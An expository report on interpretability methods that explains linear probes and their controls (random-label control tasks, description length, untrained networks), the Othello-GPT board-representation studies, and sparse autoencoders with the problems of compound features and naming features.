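A linear probe on a large layer can fit any set of labels if there are few enough examples. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and a researcher has 4,097 activation vectors. The probe has 4,096 weights and an offset, which makes 4,097 adjustable numbers. Requiring a score of +1 for every vector labelled "yes" and −1 for every other vector gives 4,097 linear equations. If the vectors are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on, these equations have a solution for any labels. The probe could therefore separate the vectors perfectly even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

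In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out what happens with more points. There are 2ᴺ ways to divide *N* points into two labelled groups. If the points are in general position in *d* dimensions, the number of these labellings that a linear classifier can separate is

2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d*)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. On a flat sheet, this gives all eight labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two failures are those in which diagonally opposite corners share a label and neighbouring corners differ. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate every labelling of 4,097 points and exactly half the labellings of 8,194. For 9,000 points, it can separate fewer than one in a million billion.

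Perfect separation of a small training set is no evidence that a layer encodes a concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had far more dimensions than images, and all 148 of their probes classified every training image correctly. Their evidence is the probes' 81 per cent accuracy on new images. Held-out testing works because a probe that has memorised random labels can't predict the labels of new examples better than chance.

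Held-out inputs are a fair test of a probe only if they differ enough from its training data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) fitted probes to activation vectors from language models that were writing out their reasoning, with one vector for each token, or piece of text. Vectors from the same answer resemble each other, so a random split would have tested the probe on near copies of its training data. They therefore split the data by question and tested each group of questions with a probe fitted to the other groups.

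Held-out testing also can't detect a shortcut that works equally well in the training and held-out sets. If the horses in a collection nearly always stand on grass, a horse probe that actually detects grass will do well on the held-out images too.

### Random labels as a control

A probe on a language model can succeed on new sentences by memorising words, because the same words recur. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang designed "control tasks" to measure this. They fitted probes to ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag.

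| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call this difference the probe's "selectivity", but this report calls it the "control gap" to avoid confusion with the selectivity of a neuron. The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the largest is nearly as accurate on random tags as on real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo has organised words by part of speech. The control also complicates comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but the control gap was larger on the second layer (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0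 points). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify from it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best model for the task is one that memorises each word's tag.

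*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which the control was misleading. Its method, which gives the language model the probing task as a prompt, scored 74 per cent on random tags. The method's control gap made it the least selective one tested, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a layer can't encode random labels. A layer that identifies each word already contains the information needed to look up its random tag, so a high control score may reflect the layer as well as the probe. This seems right, so the control gap is best understood as a check on one shortcut, memorising words, not as a measure of how much a layer encodes.

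### Counting bits and untrained networks

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability *p* to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when *p* is 0.99.

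In one of the two schemes that Voita and Titov used, Alice sends Bob the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without a probe, because none has been fitted yet. They each fit the same probe to these labels, use it to encode and decode the next batch, refit it to everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total message is short only if the probe becomes accurate from few examples.

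On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, at 96.3 against 93.7 per cent. But the description length, the amount of data needed to send the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, compared with about 5,100 for either without a probe. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, and description length was always shorter for the real ones.

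Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy gave the wrong answer here, but accuracy and description length needn't conflict. A word completely determines its random tag but only partly determines its part of speech, so the layer does contain more of the information needed for the random tags. Description length shows that a probe has to memorise a great deal to extract that information.

Another control is to probe an untrained network. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the same word vectors but had random weights in every layer above them. On a larger set of sentences, probes for part of speech reached 91.3 per cent on the word vectors alone, 95.7 per cent on a random layer and 97.8 per cent on the trained first layer. Random weights still mix each word with its neighbours, and this accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over the word vectors. Reporting only the 97.8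 per cent would therefore credit training with much that comes from the architecture. Description length follows a similar pattern, falling from 462 kilobits on the word vectors to 294 on the random layer and 192 on the trained one.

### Controls in recent work

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random tags to words, much as Hewitt and Liang did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, treats a large control gap as a sign that the network "genuinely encodes" the property. That conclusion is too strong, because a probe that doesn't memorise words may still depend on another shortcut.

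Mehrafarin and Konstas took each activation vector from a model's written-out reasoning and copied it into a second run, in which the same model had to answer the question immediately. They labelled the vector a success if the second run gave the correct answer, and a failure otherwise. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, 17 per cent of vectors were successes, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right 83 per cent of the time. They therefore reported the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability averaged 0.84 over 25 tasks.

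Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might do well just by detecting position. One control gave all the vectors at the same position a single random label. Another shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. Probes scored 0.62 and 0.55 on these controls, well below the 0.84 with the real labels. For another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe failed on a task about judging causes, scoring 0.52, slightly below its position control.

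Mehrafarin and Konstas then applied each probe to the other 24 tasks. For Llama, the average fell from 0.84 to 0.66. Some of what distinguishes successes from failures is common to many tasks, but much of what each probe learned is specific to the task it was trained on. Testing each probe only on held-out questions from its own task could not have revealed this.

### Reading a concept and encoding it

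A fitted probe's weights don't necessarily give the direction along which the network encodes the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They were writing about brain recordings, where a surgeon who used a decoder's weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

Suppose neuron 1's activity is a signal plus noise, *s* + *n*, and neuron 2's activity is the same noise, *n*. Subtracting neuron 2's activity from neuron 1's leaves *s*, so the best decoder has weights (1, −1). Neuron 2 carries no signal, but its weight is equal in size to neuron 1's because it is used to cancel the noise. The signal affects only neuron 1, so the encoding direction is (1, 0).

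In another of their examples, neuron 1's average activity differs between two conditions, but neuron 2's does not. Because the neurons' noise is correlated, the best decoder gives neuron 2 twice the weight of neuron 1. This weighting raises the correlation between the decoder's score and the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to get from one direction to the other. For a single concept, the encoding direction is proportional to Σ*w*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors, which records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. If the signal and noise are independent, with variances *S* and *N*, the calculation for the first example is:

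- neuron 1: (*S* + *N*) × 1 + *N* × (−1) = *S*
- neuron 2: *N* × 1 + *N* × (−1) = 0

The result is (*S*, 0), which points along neuron 1, as it should.

Another concept can have the same effect as noise. Suppose the two-neuron network receives pictures of dogs and cars but never trees. A dog still adds (1, 0) to the activation vector. But the direction (0.87, 0.5) separates pictures with dogs from pictures without them most widely. It is at right angles to the car direction, so it ignores cars. Along it, every picture with a dog scores 0.87 and every other picture scores 0. Along the dog direction, the lowest-scoring picture with a dog is only 0.5 above the highest-scoring picture without one. The better decoder therefore gives weight to neuron 2, even though adding a dog doesn't change that neuron.

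In real models, a probe's weights and the encoding direction differ greatly. Mehrafarin and Konstas calculated both for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The median cosine between them was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, an angle of more than 70 degrees in each case. Refitting a probe to different questions also changed its weights more than its encoding direction.

The encoding direction was almost identical to the difference between the two classes' average activation vectors, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) derives this relationship for image classifiers. Neuroscientists use the same correction to avoid attributing a signal to brain areas that only help a decoder cancel noise, as in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

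The difference between averages also has a weakness, because it includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the concept. Suppose that in the two-neuron network trees appear in 80 per cent of the pictures with dogs and 20 per cent of those without, and there are no cars. The difference between the averages is then the dog direction plus 0.6 times the tree direction, or (0.7, −0.52), which is 37 degrees away from what a dog alone adds. Trees would not affect the output of a probe with weights (0.87, −0.5), so those weights are better for detecting dogs in these pictures. The difference between averages describes how pictures with dogs differ from the rest, and neither it nor the probe's weights necessarily match the effect of a dog by itself.

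### Black and white, or mine and yours

A probe can only test the concept that the researcher chose to label. The clearest example of why this matters comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-tile board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of moves, each written as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no information about the rules or the board. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 per cent. Memorisation doesn't explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed all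 games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues fitted probes that classified each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate never below 20 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent of tiles in the trained network, but about 25 per cent in the untrained one. The moves determine the board completely, so a strong enough probe could work out the board for itself, but the high error rate on the untrained network indicates that this one couldn't. They concluded that the model encodes the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

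Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", according to whose turn it was, instead of "black" or "white". In their tests, linear probes reached 75 per cent accuracy for black, white and empty, and 99.6 per cent with the new labels.

The labels matter so much because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If "mine" and black's turn are each written as +1, and "yours" and white's turn as −1, a disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. If the layer encodes these two numbers linearly, their four combinations form the corners of a square, and "black" applies to two diagonally opposite corners. This is one of the two ways of labelling the four corners that no linear classifier can separate.

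Always guessing "empty" would be right for about 53 per cent of tiles. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of the others would be right for about 76 per cent, close to the linear probes' 75 per cent. The linear probes therefore probably detected which tiles were empty but not the colour of the others.

Both teams also changed the activation vectors to test whether the model's predicted moves would change to match. Li and colleagues adjusted the vectors step by step until their nonlinear probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal predictions and missed legal moves as errors. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the change to 0.12 with it. For boards that can't arise in legal play, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

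Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding their "mine" or "yours" direction to the vectors, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), similar interventions work in a model half as deep.

These experiments are strong evidence that the model uses information about the board, but they don't favour either set of labels, because on any given turn changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. The argument for "mine" and "yours" is that they allow a much simpler way of reading the board that works on every turn. The model also doesn't seem to depend on the whole board all the time. Late in the game, it often finds the correct moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read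 every tile. Interventions still work at that stage, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one way of finding legal moves.

They warn generally about "projecting our preconceptions", and imagine a neuron in a network that calculates gravity. The neuron's activity is the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher could call this a nonlinear encoding of distance, and another a linear encoding of distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law. Researchers should therefore try related labels before concluding that a network lacks a concept or encodes it nonlinearly. A successful probe doesn't establish which concept the network encodes either, since a probe can also detect arbitrary combinations, as in Olah's sixteen-neuron code.

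A label can also be too coarse. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, point out that an image model may represent nearby and distant cars as separate groups, while fitting one direction to the label "car" averages over both. They found that fitting one direction to as few as 50 to 100 images could average out the smaller groups. Fitting a separate direction to each image let them see such groups, as well as overlaps between concepts that people distinguish, such as buses and trucks.

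### Probes that find something else

Even with a sensible label, a probe may depend on things that usually accompany the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how far this could go by fitting probes for objects without pictures of those objects. For horses, they first fitted an ordinary probe and collected 50 pictures without horses that it wrongly identified as horses. They then fitted a second probe to separate these 50 from other pictures without horses.

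The second probe had never received a picture of a horse. Yet on the original task, such probes were right 74 per cent of the time on average, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probes. The two probes for the same object also had similar weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms.

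Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations with properties that predict the object but aren't necessary for it. The experiment shows that accuracy is poor evidence that a probe has found its intended concept, but how much of the accuracy is spurious is less clear. The first probe selected the false alarms, so they aren't a random sample of grass and fences. Some may be donkeys or cows, which share much of a horse's shape, and a probe that responds to that shape is closer to the target than one that responds to a field. The ordinary probes also had only 100 training images and no penalty on large weights, which makes them more likely to pick up accidental patterns.

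They recommend testing more than the probe's accuracy, for example by checking whether it responds to the part of the image that contains the object. They also note that researchers often scrutinise directions from unsupervised methods but rarely check whether a probe's direction matches its label.

### Tracing a probe's reading

Researchers can also trace a probe's score back to the parts of the network that produce it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) does this with transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for parts of a network, trained to predict a layer's output from its input. A transcoder breaks the layer's computation into features, and researchers can trace how much each active feature contributes to a later number, usually the score of the model's next word. Palit and colleagues used the score of a linear probe instead.

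Their main example is toxic language. A model that reads a report quoting an abusive message may continue it with a harmless word such as "removed". For each prompt to the language model Gemma 2 2B, they traced the features that contributed to a toxicity probe's output and, separately, those that contributed to the next token. They then removed different groups of features.

| Features removed | Average toxicity score | Prompts where the next token changed |
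|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Those that contribute only to the probe | 41.3 | 0% |
| Those that contribute only to the next token | 101.8 | 100% |
| Those that contribute to both | 36.5 | 38% |

Researchers can identify the features in the network that produce the probe's score, but many of them don't change which token comes next. An observer can therefore use a signal that the model may not use. This evidence covers only the model's top choice for one token, so the same features might still affect its less likely choices or what it writes later.

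The separation was also less clear for other concepts. For a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones, removing the features that contributed only to the probe reduced its score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in a quarter of the prompts. Removing the features shared by the probe and the network's output reduced the score to 2.9 and changed the token in two-thirds of the prompts. In a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, removing the features that contributed only to the truth probe had almost no effect on its score. How much a probe's score and the network's output depend on the same parts of the network seems to vary with both the concept and the model.

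## Sparse distributed features learned without labels

Linear probes for "black" and "white" did badly on Othello-GPT, but their failure didn't indicate that probes for "mine" and "yours" would do better. An unsupervised method uses no labels, so the researcher doesn't choose a concept before fitting. The researcher still decides which inputs to collect, what the method should optimise and how many features it may produce, and these choices limit what it can find. For example, a dictionary trained on a collection with no pictures of trees won't have a tree feature. Somebody also has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

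### Grouping inputs by which neurons are on

Some unsupervised methods find distributed codes without learning a dictionary. Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, count a neuron as on if its activity is above zero. They measure the distance between two images by the number of neurons that are on for one and off for the other. Starting from a target image, they then:

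1. collect the nearest images, usually five to ten including the target;
2. keep only the neurons that are in the same state for all of these images;
3. choose the 9 to 15 of those neurons whose states differ most from their usual states in the other images;
4. add every other image for which the chosen neurons are all in the same states.

One group that Chang and colleagues found in the image classifier VGG-19 included photographs labelled "oboe", "stage" and "cocktail shaker". They describe what the photographs share as "a person with a stick", which isn't one of the network's classes. The code is distributed because about a dozen neurons together define the group, and each can help define many other groups.

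They also tested the method on networks trained only to tell cats from dogs, and checked how many images in each group showed the same breed as the target. On average, 35 to 41 per cent did, depending on the network, compared with 17 to 28 per cent for groups of the images with the closest activation vectors. A random group would score about 3 per cent, since the collection has 37 breeds. The networks therefore separate breeds to some extent without being trained to, but most of the animals in a typical group were still of the wrong breed.

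This method finds one group at a time, around one image, and ignores how active each neuron is. Unlike a dictionary, it can't describe a picture of a dog and a car as a dog plus a car, because it doesn't divide an activation vector into parts.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field published a method called sparse coding. From small patches of natural photographs, it learned a dictionary of elements, a few of which could be added together with weights to approximate each patch. Most of the elements were short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that excite simple cells in the visual cortex, although nobody had labelled any edges. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, point out that finding a network's features in superposition is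 the same mathematical problem, with activation vectors in place of patches.

Sparse coding finds the activities for each new input by adjusting them repeatedly until the fit stops improving. An SAE replaces this search with one quick calculation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, preferred SAEs partly because SAEs work on billions of activation vectors. They were also concerned that a powerful search might recover features that the network could not access. The same concern leads researchers to use linear probes.

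The part of an SAE that computes the feature activities, *z* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*), is its encoder, and the part that rebuilds the activation vector, *Dz* + *c*, is its decoder. Training adjusts both to make the average of this quantity small:

‖*h* − (*Dz* + *c*)‖² + *λ*(*z*₁‖*D*₁‖ + *z*₂‖*D*₂‖ + …)

Here *D*₁ is the direction of feature 1, and ‖*D*₁‖ is its length. The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight *λ* the researcher chooses. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that without the lengths in the formula, training could reduce the penalty by making every activity smaller and every direction longer, which would leave the rebuilt vectors unchanged and the code no sparser. Other versions fix every length at 1.

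A top-k SAE keeps the *k* highest scores for each input, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone, without a penalty. The BatchTopK variant fixes the average number of active features over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others.

The type of SAE affects which concepts a single feature can detect. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a ReLU feature is on for all activation vectors on one side of a flat boundary and off for those on the other. A linear probe divides them the same way, so for any concept, some linear probe separates the examples at least as well as the best ReLU feature. This helps explain why Klotz and colleagues found that SAE features scored below probes. In a top-k SAE, a feature can also be off because other features had higher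 scores, so the vectors that activate it may form several separate regions.

### Encoder and decoder directions

Each feature in an SAE has two directions. The encoder direction, a row of *U*, determines when the feature is active. The decoder direction, a column of *D*, is what the feature adds to the rebuilt vector. The two can differ because the best way to detect a signal also involves cancelling whatever overlaps with it, as Haufe and colleagues explained for probes.

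The terminology is confusing because other researchers use the same words the other way round. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call the direction that detects a concept the "decoding direction", because it decodes the concept from the vector, and the direction that writes the concept the "encoding direction". In their terms, an SAE's encoder contains decoding directions and its decoder contains encoding directions. Researchers should use the direction that detects a concept to find out whether it is present. The direction that writes the concept is better for estimating how it affects the network's output, or for adding or removing it, though Doumanoglou and colleagues note that many earlier studies used detecting directions for these purposes.

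### Finding dog, car and tree without labels

The two-neuron network shows what sparsity contributes. Suppose a researcher has many of its activation vectors but doesn't know that it represents dog, car and tree along three directions 120 degrees apart.

The standard tool for summarising unlabelled vectors is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, notes that an autoencoder with no nonlinear step and no sparsity penalty cannot reconstruct its input better than PCA.

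PCA fails here. If each concept occurs independently with probability *p*, the variance along a direction *w* of length 1 is

*p*(1 − *p*) × [(*w*·dog)² + (*w*·car)² + (*w*·tree)²].

For three directions 120 degrees apart, the sum in square brackets is 1.5 whatever *w* is. The vectors vary equally in every direction, so PCA doesn't favor any axes. Changing how often each object appears doesn't help much. If dogs appear in 30% of pictures and cars and trees in 10% each, the first axis is the dog direction, but the second is (0, 1), which contrasts cars with trees. PCA also can't find more than two axes in two dimensions.

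Sparsity does depend on the directions of the dictionary elements. Three elements of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, can rebuild every activation vector exactly with activities that are never negative, whichever way the elements point. But the total activity required changes with their orientation. The table shows the average total activity per picture, which is the sparsity penalty before multiplying by *λ*.

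| Elements of the dictionary | Each concept in one picture in ten | Each concept in half of all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, car and tree directions | 0.30 | 1.13 |
| The same, turned by 30 degrees | 0.47 | 1.30 |
| The same, turned by 60 degrees | 0.51 | 1.13 |

When concepts are rare, most pictures that contain any concept contain only one. The dog, car and tree directions describe such a picture with one element at activity 1, and no other rotation has a lower average penalty. Minimising the penalty would therefore find the three directions without labels.

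Turning the dictionary by 60 degrees makes its elements point along the vectors for the three pairs of concepts, such as dog and car. When each concept appears in half of all pictures, pairs are as common as single concepts, so the original and turned dictionaries describe the pictures equally sparsely. If the concepts were more common, the turned dictionary would give the sparser description. Sparsity therefore finds the right directions in this example only because each concept is absent from most pictures.

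### A feature for a dog with a car

A larger dictionary creates a different problem. An exact description of a picture with a dog and a car uses the dog and car elements at activity 1 each, for a total of 2. If the researcher allows a fourth element, it could point along (0.5, 0.87), the vector for that pair, and describe the picture by itself at activity 1. The objective therefore rewards a "dog-and-car" feature, although the network represents dogs and cars separately.

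The saving is small if the concepts are independent and rare. If each appears in one picture in ten, a dog and a car appear together without a tree in 0.9 per cent of pictures, and the average total activity falls from 0.297 to 0.288. The saving would be larger if dogs and cars often appeared together. A dictionary with six elements could give each of the six non-zero states its own element, and the average would fall to 0.27. Like Olah's sixteen-neuron code for coloured shapes, this dictionary would have an element for every combination, but no element would be active in every picture of a dog.

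The fourth feature also changes the dog feature. With three features, the simplest encoder detects the dog and the car in this picture at half strength each, which leaves a squared error of 0.25. The "dog-and-car" feature removes this error, but only if the dog and car features are off when it is on. The dog feature meets this condition with encoder weights of (1.5, −0.29) and an offset of −0.5, which give 1 for a dog alone, 0.5 for a dog with a tree and 0 for a dog with a car. Its decoder direction is still (1, 0), so it now differs from the encoder direction. The dog feature now misses every dog that appears with a car, which is one dog in ten. With three features, it missed only the one in a hundred that appeared with both a car and a tree. Someone scoring it against labels might conclude that the network detects dogs poorly.

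*Tree SAE* (2026) describes both effects in real SAEs. A "red triangle" feature can rebuild the vectors just as well as separate "red" and "triangle" features, with fewer active features. If one feature specialises in the name "Lily", sparsity may cause a more general feature for female names to respond to every female name except Lily.

By contrast, varied data favour separate elements when the dictionary is small. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". With a very small vocabulary, this saves words until the person has to describe a tree alone, which takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Similarly, if "dog-and-car" replaced "dog" in the toy dictionary, describing a dog alone would take "dog-and-car" plus an element that points away from "car", since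 (0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0). No method can separate two concepts that always occur together in the data.

Peng and colleagues also consider a layer whose activation vectors are sums of a few elements from a fixed set, with the elements occurring in every combination. They prove that any smaller dictionary that describes these vectors exactly must use, for some input, at least twice as many elements as the original dictionary ever needs. This result still allows compounds, because it covers only smaller dictionaries and the input that needs the most elements. Adding "dog-and-car" makes the dictionary larger and leaves the maximum at two elements, but it lowers the average, which the SAE objective rewards.

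*MetaSAEs* (2026) discourages compound features directly by adding a penalty for features that a combination of other features can replace. The resulting features were active together less often and were easier to describe, but the reconstruction error rose by 9.3 per cent. The objective alone doesn't determine whether the dictionary trained with the penalty or the one trained without it is a better account of the network.

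### Anthropic's dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

Two studies by the AI company Anthropic did much to popularize SAEs. Bricken and colleagues studied a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 features in detail. Their main claim was that its features were much more monosemantic (responsive to a single concept) than the neurons.

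Their most detailed example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the model's training text, but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the feature. Monarch butterflies, a class about as rare, made up only about 1.3 per cent of the images that activated AlexNet's Monarch neuron. Script is far easier to recognise than a butterfly, so this isn't a fair comparison of features and neurons in general. But within the language model, the neuron whose activity was most similar to the feature's responded to a mixture of languages, of which Arabic was only a small part.

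The feature was less selective when only slightly active. Arabic script accounted for 98 per cent of the tokens that activated it strongly but only 25 per cent of those that activated it weakly. It also failed to activate on some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active. Bricken and colleagues found that removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and that text generated with the feature fixed at a high level matched their interpretation.

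They chose such examples because they were easy to check, so they also scored a wider sample. One team member rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using inputs from across each one's range of activity. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't suggest what the neuron responded to. To measure how much the dictionary missed, they replaced the layer's activation vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions of them. This preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, or 94.5 per cent with the largest dictionary.

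In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were active at least once.

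Templeton and colleagues reported features for many concepts, including famous people, cities, errors in computer code and deception. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to both mentions and photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. This invariance resembles that of the Halle Berry cell. They cautioned that knowing about lies is different from being able to lie, or from actually lying. They also acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features captured the model's computations.

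### How features get their names

An SAE doesn't supply names. To name a feature, a researcher usually reads the inputs that activate it most and looks for something they have in common. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the name therefore comes from a set of examples and not from the feature's direction. They treat a concept as a set of inputs too, and define three levels of match:

- Detection: the feature is on for every input that has the concept.
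- Separation: it is also off for every other input in the collection.
- Approximation: it is also off for other activation vectors, including ones unlike anything in the collection.

A list of the strongest examples can't show even that a feature detects a concept, because it contains no inputs that the feature missed. Strong examples can also mislead about weaker activity, as they do for neurons. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found a similar pattern for directions that represent labelled concepts. Among the scores for parts of an input labelled with a concept, only the strongest 5 to 10 per cent were a reliable sign of it, and including weaker scores made detection worse. Most images with a concept had at least one part with a very high score. A name based on strong activity may therefore be right about whole images but wrong about most of the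 places where the feature is weakly active.

Because nobody can read examples for millions of features, researchers use language models to describe them. In Bricken and colleagues' version, Claude reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. It then uses only that description to predict the feature's activity on 60 new passages of nine tokens each. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual activity. Half of the passages come from across the feature's range of activity, so a description that fits only the strongest examples scores lower. Claude also used descriptions of features and neurons to judge which tokens each one makes more likely to come next. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

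Templeton and colleagues instead had the model Claude 3 Opus rate how well text that activates a feature fits the feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Text that strongly activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature was almost all about the bridge, while weaker activations also came from text about other bridges and tourist attractions. These ratings measure false alarms but not misses, because the model rated only text that activated the feature.

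Researchers can also test whether a feature's inputs belong together without naming the feature. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) take pairs of images that activate a feature and measure how many other features each pair shares. A feature that responded to both islands and musical instruments got a low score. Filus and Pokuciński describe a feature as a detector of recurring patterns, not a true concept, which seems right, since "dog-and-car" could also score highly.

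None of these methods solves the disjunction problem. If two descriptions fit almost the same passages, they will get almost the same score. This is a particular problem when one description names an abstract concept and the other names the words that usually come with it.

### Features for reasoning

Several research groups have reported SAE features for reasoning. They compared a model's step-by-step reasoning with other text and selected the features whose activity differed most. But the two kinds of text also differ in wording, since the reasoning text is full of phrases such as "wait" and "let us consider".

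Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, show why sparsity may favour the wording. They imagine that reasoning adds two things to an activation vector: a fixed cue along one direction, such as the effect of the word "wait", and a part that varies with the content and spreads over many directions. If the directions are at right angles to one another, the sparsity penalty reduces each activity by *λ*/2 and sets any activity smaller than that to zero. Suppose the cue has activity 1, and the other part has the same overall length but is divided equally among 100 directions, at 0.1 each. With *λ* = 0.4, the cue keeps an activity of 0.8 and the other part disappears, even though the dictionary contains all the correct directions.

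They set three requirements for testing real features. A reasoning feature should be more active on reasoning than on other text. It should not respond to ordinary text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases. It should also stay active when someone paraphrases the reasoning.

The main experiments used three language models and two collections of written-out reasoning, in 14 combinations of model, layer and collection. For each combination, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the tokens or short phrases that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. This raised the activity of 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination. Those figures include small effects, and they count a feature if any one of several ways of inserting the words raised its activity. Across all 14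 combinations, about 44 per cent of the 1,400 features showed a large effect.

That left 364 candidates that did not clearly respond to inserted words. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 from each combination, or 248 in all, by having another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, try to prove each one wrong:

1. Gemini reads the text that activates the feature and proposes what the feature detects.
2. It writes text that fits the proposal but involves no reasoning. This counts as a false alarm if the feature reaches at least half of its highest activity on the original reasoning.
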